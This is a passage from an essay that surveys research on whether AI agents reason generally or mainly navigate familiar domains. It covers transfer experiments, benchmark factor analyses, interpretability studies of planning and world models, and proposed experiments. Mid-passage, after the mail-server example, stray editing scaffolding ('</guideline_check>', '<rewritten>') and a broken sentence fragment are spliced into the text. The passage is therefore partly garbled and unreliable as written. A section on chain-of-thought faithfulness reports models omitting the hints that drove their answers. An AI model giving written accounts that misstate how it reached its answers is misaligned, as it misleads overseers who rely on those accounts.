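Within an environment, skill carried over very well from easier to harder tasks. Training the 7B model only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. So the model had learned more than memorised solutions, though most of what it learned was specific to WebShop.

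We would expect this result if training teaches models how to navigate a particular domain. It is weaker evidence about the reasoning a model already has, because even a person who reasons well would not get much better at Minecraft by spending a week learning an online shop's search page. The experiment shows that what these models gained from training was mostly knowledge of one environment.

### Shared knowledge and action formats

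The gains that carried over often have an ordinary explanation. For example, the 7B model's WebShop score rose from 28.59 to 47.07 after training on SearchQA. Before this training, the model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the shop's search bar. Afterward, it searched for the key details, a habit it had picked up from looking for answers to questions.

Prior knowledge also affects transfer. Training in almost any environment helped with TextCraft and BabyAI, which Xi and colleagues attribute to how little background knowledge these two require. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that training on mathematics, code or science transfers well because models have already read so much about these subjects, while training on abstract logic brings little benefit elsewhere. Both findings fit the navigation account, since they suggest that transfer is easiest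 when the model already has the knowledge it needs, either because the new task requires little or because earlier training supplied it.

Differences in action format between environments can also hinder transfer. The 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training on BabyAI. BabyAI shows the agent a list of valid actions at every step, but WebShop does not. According to Xi and colleagues, the model came to depend on the list and could no longer choose valid actions without it. This can't be the full explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36.

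ALFWorld performance was hard to improve through training in other environments for a different reason. ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens", so an agent that gets the format wrong can't tell why the action failed. A low score may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the commands more than poor reasoning.

### When training makes an agent worse elsewhere

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports a more discouraging result with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers first gave the model some practice data from three of four environments, then trained it with reinforcement learning in one environment at a time. Scores in the training environment rose by 20 to 61 points, but all 12 held-out scores fell.

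Training in a realistic household environment hurt the model's performance in a similar environment more than training on a puzzle did. Its score on SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, fell from 18% to 10% after training on ALFWorld, the household environment, but only to 13% after training on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Liu and colleagues suggest that training preserves other skills better when the environment gives the agent more information and requires longer plans, though they call the evidence from four environments indicative rather than conclusive.

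They then tested the first half of this idea by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as the colour of a wall. In all six comparisons, average held-out performance was 6% to 43% higher than after training without these details. An agent that has to ignore irrelevant details presumably relies less on the exact wording of one environment. But only one of the nine held-out scores for the model with practice data rose above its starting level, so the method mainly made held-out performance fall less.

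### Training in two environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second. It usually kept most of what it had learned in the first. For example, when the model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft, its WebShop score fell from 86.5 to 86.3 after the second stage, and its TextCraft score was slightly higher than after training on TextCraft alone.

Scores rose much less in the three environments the model had never trained in. Averaged over all 20 ordered pairs of training environments, they were 3.8 points above the untrained model's, barely more than the 3.4-point gain from training in one environment. The order of training also mattered. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than training in the reverse order.

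Training on all five environments together gave good results in all five, but left no unseen environment for testing transfer. The model may therefore have learned only those five domains.

### Learning to predict what an environment will do

The most striking transfer comes from a model trained to predict environments rather than act in them. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains models to read what has happened so far and the agent's next action, then write what the agent would see. If the agent runs a command in a terminal, for example, the model has to write the terminal's output.

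In one experiment, the team took a model with no earlier training in prediction and trained it with reinforcement learning on terminal data alone. Another AI model scored each prediction against the real output for format, accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness.

| Domain | Before | After training on terminal data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 | +14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | +11.5 |
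| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | +11.8 |
| Tool calls through the MCP standard | 53.5 | 58.5 | +5.0 |

Scores in the three held-out domains rose by 9.4 points on average, about two thirds of the gain in the terminal. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes this to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions and how errors spread.

Another explanation is that the model learned the basic requirements of the prediction task. The held-out gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which seems very fast for learning how environments work in general. A model new to the task could quickly learn to give complete answers in the right format, which would raise its scores in every domain.

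A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict environments, then used it as an agent without further training. Its scores improved on all seven benchmarks, including three that tested kinds of tasks absent from the prediction training. On one of those three, Claw-Eval, its score rose from 53.6 to 64.9.

The model's written reasoning suggests how prediction helped. In one task, a mail server rejected messages to a mailing list. Before training, the model assumed that the server chose a delivery route before checking whether the recipient existed, so it kept changing routes until it ran out of time. After training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject the address before choosing a route, and it added the list to the known recipients. The predictions it stated during such tasks were right 78.3% of the time after training,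 up from 69.9% before.

text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Predicting a result, acting on the prediction and fixing the right setting is close to how a general reasoner uses a world model. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a prediction exercise to ordinary agent training also improved agents in the environments where they trained. Neither result settles the dispute, because mail servers are well documented and the model may have become better at recalling how they work. But together they suggest that how far training transfers depends on what the model has to learn. Rewarding success encourages whatever works in one environment, and adding prediction also requires the model to learn what its actions do.

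### Would enough environments make an agent general?

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that generality comes from practice under many different sets of rules. They separate this from collecting more attempts at the same tasks, or more tasks under the same rules. Two environments $E$ and $E'$ count as different only if an agent could notice the difference, which they measure by

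$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\ P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

Here $z_{1:H}$ is the record of what the agent does and sees over $H$ steps, $\pi$ is a way of acting, and $D$ measures the distance between the two distributions of records. The distance is zero if the agent could not tell the environments apart however it acted.

The panel with unlabelled buttons shows why this might work. An agent that trains on one panel can learn which buttons open the hatch. If it trains on thousands of panels with different wiring, no single sequence of presses will open every hatch, so it does better to learn to test the buttons and infer the wiring. But this would count as general reasoning only if it also worked on problems that were nothing like panels.

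Experiments confirm that training in a variety of environments helps agents, at least with software tools. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from zero to 1,978, and the average score on four tool-use tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The improvement slowed after about 500 environments.

At Apple, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, trained 849 models to find out what kind of variety matters. They generated 64 imaginary apps, such as shops and messaging services, and had the models imitate a stronger model's successful solutions. With up to 512 training tasks, it was best to take them all from eight apps. From 4,096 tasks upwards, it was best to spread them over all 64. The results fit the formula

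$$\hat{P} = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A S D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the predicted score on unseen apps and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first factor sets a ceiling, which rises with the number of apps $A$, the number of different databases per task $S$ and the amount of distracting data $D$. The second describes how close a model gets to that ceiling as the number of tasks per app $T$ grows. More tasks in the same apps therefore stop helping, while more apps keep raising the limit. On the largest training runs, which the researchers had left out when fitting the formula, its average error was 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that counted only tasks had an error of 0.171.

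This is strong evidence that varied training produces skills that work in new apps. But the test apps, like the training apps, had documented functions, and many served similar everyday purposes. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in one fictional world and found that they did equally well in others of the same size with entirely new facts. The agents had therefore learned to search rather than memorised answers, but here too, every world posed the same kind of task. An agent that can only handle familiar kinds of problems could do all of this if its training covered enough of them. The evidence for general reasoning would be much stronger if training on apps improved agents at something like the ARC-AGI-3 games.

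### From small models to frontier ones

The weakest transfer results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all released in 2024. Size made no visible difference in Xi and colleagues' study, where the 3B and 7B models improved almost equally in held-out environments, but both models are tiny by current standards.

Training may transfer better in frontier models. Liu and colleagues found that letting a model reason step by step during training was crucial for preserving its other skills, and frontier models reason at far greater length. By contrast, when Xi and colleagues trained a 3B model on the easier BabyAI tasks, its average attempt shrank from 625 tokens to 161. Frontier models also train in many environments at once, which makes losses like those seen after training on BabyAI alone less likely.

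Larger models may also have less to gain. In the Apple experiments, training on the full set of apps raised a 4B model's score on the AppWorld benchmark from 14.7% to 66.4%, and a 27B model's from 61.5% to 81.5%. In another part of *Qwen-AgentWorld*, training in fictional search worlds improved a 35B model's score on real web searches by 16.3 points and a 397B model's by 3.9. The larger model started much higher, but training still closed only 13% of its gap to a perfect score, compared with 25% for the smaller one. A small gain in a strong model could mean that its skill was already general, or that the training covered little that was new to it.

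Outsiders can't easily repeat these experiments on frontier models, because they can't be sure that any environment is held out.

### One common factor in benchmark scores

Scores across many models offer indirect evidence about frontier models. If one general ability drives performance, a model that does well on one benchmark should do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that this is usually so, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks (1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically). The median is nearly as high for benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as for those from the same field (0.79).

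Researchers can also compute the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, called the first principal component. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it accounts for about half the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, puts it at 79% for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The last two studies took their scores from the same leaderboard, so they don't independently confirm each other.

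Broad training could produce a strong common factor in agents' scores even without general reasoning. Suppose coding, mathematics and web browsing depend on separate abilities, and a developer works on all three for every release, raising the scores in each from 20 to 50 to 80. The scores would be perfectly correlated even though practice in one never helped another. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation, as opposed to the "deep" explanation, in which a single ability improves everything.

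Release dates account for about half the variation in Zhu's common factor, which is one reason to take the contingent explanation seriously. When Zhu removed the trend over time, the factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The rest could still reflect broad training, since a company with more money can improve more skills at once than a rival releasing a model in the same month.

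A single factor also misses some differences between models. Zhu predicted scores on a held-out benchmark better from three factors than from one when using the best-fitting statistical methods, though other methods gave the opposite result. Epoch AI's second component distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI regards this as only slight evidence for the contingent explanation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind Epoch AI's single capability score, also acknowledges that one number can't fully describe a model.

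Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations with an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual. ARC-AGI-3 came close to this when it appeared in 2026. At first, the common factor predicted scores on it poorly. Some models that did well on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles did badly on ARC-AGI-3's games, while a few others soon solved nearly all of them. The deep explanation does not easily account for models that did well on only one of the two tests. The contingent explanation requires that the developers of the successful models had trained them on something similar.

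## What do the models' internal workings show?

The experiments so far measure what agents do, but on any finite test, enough shortcuts can produce the same behavior as planning. On the panel with three lamps and a hidden switch, an agent following 16 rules, each giving the best button to press in one state, would open the hatch as quickly as an agent that knew how the buttons interact. With twenty lamps, the full list of rules would be enormous, but a few hundred shortcuts might still cover every case a tester tries.

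More varied tests make this less likely but don't rule it out, so researchers also examine the numbers a model computes between receiving its input and producing its output. Most of this work uses small or old models, because outsiders can't inspect the leading closed ones.

### Reading activations and changing them

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. In the open model GPT-OSS-20B, each list has 2,880 numbers. In probing, researchers record the activations and train a small separate program, the probe, to predict some fact from them, such as where a piece stands on a board. If the probe predicts correctly on new cases, the activations contain that information.

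A probe can detect information in a model's activations even if the model never uses that information. So researchers also change the activations while the model runs and check whether its output changes as expected.

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), probes could read the whole board from its activations. When researchers edited the activations to flip a piece, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It had learned to track the board and used that information to predict moves.

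### Arithmetic by rough estimate and last digit

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =". To see which components mattered, they replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem, such as 21 + 17. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the important components accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

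Most of these neurons followed narrow rules. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range slightly more likely. Many such rules together favoured 158. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind, and concluded that the models neither memorised answers nor followed a general procedure like the one children learn.

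*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), reports a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

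The model applied its narrow last-digit rule very widely. The rule helped it to predict the end time of an astronomical measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, and to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. So a model made of narrow rules can still use them in situations that look nothing like arithmetic exercises.

This is good evidence that models do short sums by shortcuts, but weak evidence about longer problems, because the models had to answer at once without writing any steps. People also recall that 7 × 8 is 56 without working it out, and they can still reason about what to multiply. To judge an agent on a long task, researchers would have to trace how it chooses each step, over hundreds of steps, and find out whether those choices also come from narrow rules.

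### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts well must have learned the rules behind its data. They trained a 109-million-parameter model on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

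$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers trained the model further on examples of this force and asked it to predict the rest. If it had learned to predict orbits by learning gravity, this should have been easy. Instead, its predictions implied a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't even depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

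The team's Othello results suggest that a model's internal board can be incomplete. When they trained a model to write out the board, it often got pieces wrong, yet the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. It had learned enough about the board to predict moves, which was all its original training required. This knowledge still helped with other tasks. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learned to identify the player with more pieces with 96% accuracy if it had first trained on moves, and 75% if it had not.

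Similar models can represent gravitational force when they are trained differently. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins without giving the model information about which bins were neighbours. Liu's team instead used ordinary coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the model could see. With 100 positions, probes could recover the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit, as in Kepler's description. With only two, they could recover the gravitational force almost exactly.

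The version that fitted ellipses predicted orbits better over long stretches, so training for prediction did not favor Newton's law. The ellipse-fitting version resembles a navigator because it has an excellent method for one kind of question. But the evidence for the Newtonian version comes from probes, so it doesn't prove that this version used the force to make its predictions.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them. The prompt labelled the forces only as "outcomes". Most of their predictions for the remaining forces were poor. The models had surely read about Newton's law, so they either failed to recognise that it applied or failed to calculate with it.

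Running the full experiment on a frontier agent would require training it further on many small tasks that share one set of rules, which only its developer could do. The rules would also have to be new, since the agent could otherwise recall them from a textbook.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The clearest evidence that models plan internally comes from poetry. Lindsey's team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team then examined the model's features, which are patterns of activation that researchers can link to a concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

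When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it, so the planned word influenced the whole line. In 25 other poems, they switched on a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

The team found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and says its tools give satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, therefore looked for planning in 23 open models with a simpler intervention. To change a rhyme from "sing" to "light", they computed

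$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{light}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sing}})$$

where each $\bar{x}$ is the average activation near the end of first lines with that rhyme. They then added $s$ to the model's activations at a single position. One model had continued a poem with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar's team concluded that even models with a billion parameters plan this way. Ma and Rui (2026) are more cautious in *Where's the Plan?*. Their probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three open families. But changing the activations there redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the time. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line while writing the second.

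Intervening on that last word is weaker evidence of planning, because it would also change the rhyme in a model that looked back for one only when it needed it. The words in between are better evidence. Maar's team removed the last word from each second line, hid the first line, and had the model fill the gap. It produced the right rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line already pointed to that rhyme.

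These studies show that a language model can plan further ahead than the next word. They don't show whether agents navigate familiar problems or reason generally, because rhyming couplets are very familiar and a system limited to familiar problems can plan ahead too. The plans are also short, since the rhyme comes about eight word fragments after the line break.

On longer problems, models seem to work out the answer as they write. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations during written reasoning. They used 12 kinds of task and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on the tasks. One task was to decide whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times. The probes did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, when their accuracy exceeded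 90%. On easier questions, the probes could sometimes roughly predict the answer early on.

Xu and colleagues call this a "myopic" planning horizon. But a person counting digits wouldn't know the answer early either, and could still have a clear plan for finding it. In a long agent task, it would be better to probe for a decision that a planner must make in advance, such as which part of a program to change first. Researchers would then have to alter that decision inside the model and see whether the agent's later actions changed too.

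### A blurry map of the maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B as an agent in mazes. The model saw a complete text map of each maze and moved towards a goal square one step at a time. In the smallest mazes, which were seven squares wide, 97% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 79% in mazes 15 squares wide. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, as we would expect if the agent was using the layout rather than remembering particular mazes.

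When the maze contained a key but no door, the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with goals. We would expect this kind of mistake from an agent that navigates familiar problems.

The team then used probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. The probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly. They usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but were much worse at finding walls. In mazes 11 squares wide, 74% of the agent's bad moves would have been good ones on this internal map, so an inaccurate map could explain many of them.

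That figure is hard to interpret without comparing it to random moves. On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a random move would have a good chance of matching the map. In the most maze-like grids, where fewer directions lead towards the goal, only 37% of the bad moves matched.

The researchers also tried to read the agent's next ten moves from its activations, before and after it wrote out its reasoning.

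| Moves the probe had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 40% | 54% | 25% |
| First four moves | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| First five moves | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

Reasoning made the agent's next move easier to decode and later moves harder. Accuracy approached zero beyond about eight moves. Random guessing is a weak baseline here, because an agent crossing a maze often takes several steps in the same direction. A probe that detected only the first move and predicted that the agent would repeat it might do quite well.

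The study supports the claim that this agent had a rough internal map, but not that it used the map to plan, because the team didn't alter the map to test this. The next step is to move the goal on the internal map and see whether the agent walks to the wrong square. A frontier agent on a long task would have to build its map by exploring, whereas this experiment showed the agent the whole maze. Arghal and colleagues chose this design partly because even frontier models did badly when they could see only part of the maze.

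### Giving "attack" a new meaning

The internal evidence most favourable to general reasoning comes from Mystery Blocksworld, the planning problem with misleading names. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) examined how the open reasoning model QwQ-32B solves it. The researchers took 300 four-block puzzles and disguised each in 15 ways, one of which changed "pick up" to "attack". The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and about a third of the puzzles in that version.

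Over about 7,000 word fragments of reasoning, the model's activations for "attack" became more like those for the words that meant "pick up" in the other versions. The model was forming a representation of the action based on its effect rather than its name.

Interventions suggest that these codes affected accuracy. When the researchers averaged the codes from successful attempts across versions and added them early in new ones, accuracy rose by up to ten points. When they subtracted the codes, accuracy fell by 2.9 points more than in a control experiment. The effects were modest, and in the early layers even random changes helped, perhaps by weakening a word's usual meaning.

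The model may have been gradually matching the puzzle to Blocksworld, which it knew well. Its codes came to resemble those it used in the ordinary version. When the disguise consisted of random strings, the model named Blocksworld in its reasoning and used only about 2,000 word fragments, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the others. The researchers saw no such recognition with the misleading words, but that doesn't rule it out.

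A stronger test would use a domain that isn't based on a familiar one and an agent that has to discover what each action does. If the same kind of internal code appeared while a frontier agent explored, and changing it altered the agent's later plans, that would be direct evidence that the agent had built a world model during the task.

### Does written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

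Most of what researchers know about frontier agents' reasoning comes from the text the agents write, which may not match the computation behind their answers. After adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the one, but its activations showed that it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a rule for the last digit. It had learned the explanation from texts about arithmetic, separately from how it learned to add.

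Researchers often test this match, called faithfulness, by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models mentioned using such hints less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a lower failure rate, with reasoning-trained models omitting hidden hints in roughly 40% of cases. The rate evidently depends on the models and the hints.

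Written reasoning that leaves out a hint can still be useful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. It can also be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. In Xu's experiments, models that had to answer the digit-counting question without written steps did little better than chance, so the steps must have helped models reach the answer.

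Reasoning that looks accurate still needs a causal test. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for internal concepts that a model used both when reasoning in writing and when answering directly, then removed them and measured how much less likely the answer became. A close match between the two sets of concepts did not reliably show that they drove the answer.

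Activations can also contain information that is missing from the text. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) found that activations predicted which steps mattered for the answer better than the written words did. Probes could identify these steps even before the model had written the ones that followed.

A coding agent's account of tracing a fault is weak evidence that it found the fault that way, especially if it could easily have recalled the repair. The world models that GPT-6 Astra wrote are better evidence where Astra ran them as programs, because a program that finds the route is part of how Astra solved the problem. To test whether an agent uses its notes in ordinary language, researchers could change one rule in the notes partway through a long task and see whether the agent's next moves follow the altered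 rule. This test would not require access to the model's activations.

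## Which experiments would separate the two accounts?

An agent could fail on an unfamiliar problem under either account, so a single failure or success is weak evidence for one over the other. The accounts differ in which changes to a problem should lower an agent's performance, and by how much compared with people's. The table gives each account's predictions for five changes to a familiar task.

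| What changes | If agents mostly navigate | If agents reason generally |
|---|---|---|
| Surface: new names or format | Success falls sharply, most of all where the names gave the problem away | Success falls slightly, and extra reasoning recovers most of the loss |
| Structure: new rules of equal difficulty | Success falls much more than it does for people | Success falls about as much as it does for people |
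| Expectations: a rule contradicts the usual one | After failing, agents try variations on the expected method | After failing, agents test the expectation and drop it |
| Length: more steps of the same kind | Success holds up under familiar rules and falls quickly under new ones | Success falls at a similar rate under both |
| Reasoning time: agents get more of it | It helps mainly with familiar rules | It helps at least as much with new rules |

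Varying problem length or reasoning time can help separate the two accounts only if researchers also vary familiarity, because any solver makes more mistakes on longer problems and almost any solver does better with more time to think.

### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of this kind on both models and people. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

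Nine language models solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants showed the opposite pattern, solving 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. This suggests that the models did not do worse on the altered riddles simply because those riddles were harder.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. When models had memorised a riddle well, they were more likely to solve it and less likely to solve its altered version, and the navigation account predicts both effects.

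However, no model used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so we can't tell from the experiment how more reasoning time would have changed the results. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% right across both kinds of riddle. Some altered riddles are strange questions, such as what to call a fly with wings, so it may be reasonable to suspect a trick. A better experiment would use problems with checkable solutions and change their rules.

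### Crossing names with rules

Such an experiment needs four kinds of task, because names and rules can each be familiar or new.

| | Familiar rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | Stacking blocks, with actions such as "pick up" and "stack" | A turntable, with the actions "turn" and "paint" |
| New names | The same block problems with random strings as names | The same turntable problems with random strings as names |

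The turntable is an invented example. It holds six coloured trays, one of them under a brush. "Turn" moves every tray round by one place. "Paint" gives the tray under the brush the colour of the tray opposite and reverses the direction the table turns. The goal is to get each tray to a specified colour.

Every solver gets the complete written rules, so changing the names removes no information. A second run could hide the rules and let solvers discover them by acting, which would show whether agents have trouble finding rules or planning with them.

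Random names can hurt an agent by hiding what kind of problem it faces and by making the rules harder to keep track of. On the turntable there should be no known problem to recognise, so any loss from renaming comes only from the rules being harder to track. If renaming lowers an agent's score by 12 points on the block problems and 4 on the turntable, about 8 of the 12 points were probably lost because the new names hid the kind of problem. Experiments that only rename familiar problems, like those with planning tasks, can't separate the two effects.

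The familiar names on the turntable have to describe what the actions do. If "paint" turned the table, the task would have new rules and also contradict expectations. Researchers should test that too, but as a separate condition.

### Making the comparison fair

The simplest way to match problems for difficulty is by the length of their shortest solutions. A computer can find a shortest solution with breadth-first search, which tries every action, then every sequence of two, and so on until one reaches the goal. Suppose the trays two and three turns away from the brush both need repainting. The shortest solution takes six actions: turn three times, paint, turn once in the other direction, and paint. The three-block problem described earlier also takes six. A solver that paints each tray once, in the order they arrive, needs nine, because the first coat makes the table turn away from the second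 tray.

Debnath and colleagues measured difficulty by shortest solution length, but their search hit its limit on 74 of 200 Blocksworld tasks. Dropping such tasks leaves mostly the easier ones. An old shortcut from AI planning, which estimates solution length by assuming that actions never undo anything, might help with the unsolved tasks. On tasks that the search could solve, the shortcut's ranking had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by true solution length, but the researchers warn that this may not hold as well for harder tasks.

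Two problems with equally long solutions can still differ in difficulty, since one may have more ways to go wrong. Researchers should also match the number of available actions and the share of states from which the goal can't be reached. Human results can then help show whether the problems still differ in difficulty.

The harness has to stay the same throughout, including its memory, tools and number of attempts. On the hidden-rule games of Learn2Play Bench, Li and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average peak score from 57% to 74% just by moving it from OpenCode to OpenAI's own harness, Codex. An effect of that size could easily hide the effect of new rules. Agents that are allowed to write code can write their own breadth-first search, so it would be sensible to run the whole experiment once with code and once without.

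People should work on the same tasks with the same written rules, and the researchers should decide beforehand whose results count. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, recruited 517 people online and found that their effort varied widely, so the researchers used the 80th percentile of 20 attempts as the human score for each problem. This score reasonably represents an engaged player, but no one person necessarily performs that well on every problem. For the crossed experiment, an average over everyone who passes an attention check would be better, because new rules could do little to lower a human score that is close to 100%.

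Human performance also reflects more than general reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people, like language models, rely on pattern matching for everyday causal reasoning because it suits the problems they usually face. The experiment can therefore show whether agents depend on familiarity more than people do, but not whether agents can reason without it. It also helps if the human participants have never seen the "familiar" puzzles, because both sets of rules are then new to them and any difference between their scores on the two sets reflects only difficulty.

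### Is the structure really unfamiliar?

Researchers can start by writing the rules from scratch after the model's training has ended and keeping them off the internet. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* suggests changing the rules, goals or number of players of existing games, or combining two games into one. This takes less work than inventing a game and gives people a sensible starting point, but every variant is related to at least one known game. The program-length test from *ARC-AGI-3* could help check whether a variant is too close to a known game. If one short program solves both the turntable and some well-known puzzle, the turntable is probably not new enough.

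The next step is to show the model the rules under random names, then ask which known problem they most resemble and how it would solve that problem. If the model names a problem that is truly similar, and the standard method for that problem also works on the new one, the structure fails the check. A wrong answer is weaker evidence, since a model may use a resemblance that it doesn't report. The researchers should ask in a separate session so that the question doesn't give the agent a hint.

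Finally, researchers can search training data for examples similar to the new tasks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did this for existing benchmarks, using the public training data of Olmo 3. They turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and found the training texts closest to each test problem. Another model then judged whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test problem.

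The search covered all the later training data but only 1% of the data from the first and largest stage. It still found such relatives for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The usual filters compare wording, and none removed more than 6.5% of these relatives. Checking only that no test question appears word for word in the training data would therefore miss most of them.

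Training on relatives of one task can also make other tasks easier. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, the model's score rose by about 20 points on both halves. Its score on a similar test from another source barely changed, though it was close to chance on that test. The search in the crossed experiment therefore has to cover relatives of the whole family of turntable problems.

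For the leading closed models, researchers can search public data to estimate what web text the models were trained on, but this search can't uncover private practice environments that resemble the test. It would therefore be worth running the experiment on an open model too, even a weaker one.

These checks estimate how familiar a task is but cannot prove that it is new. Before testing any agents, researchers could rank 50 sets of rules by how many similar sets the search finds. The navigation account predicts that agents will do better on the more familiar tasks, even among tasks that people find equally hard. Ranking the tasks in advance would answer the complaint that sceptics call a task unfamiliar only after an agent has failed at it.

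### What 200 tasks can and can't show

Suppose the experiment gives the following results for the tasks with familiar names. The numbers are invented, with 200 independent tasks in each cell.

| | Familiar rules | New rules | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
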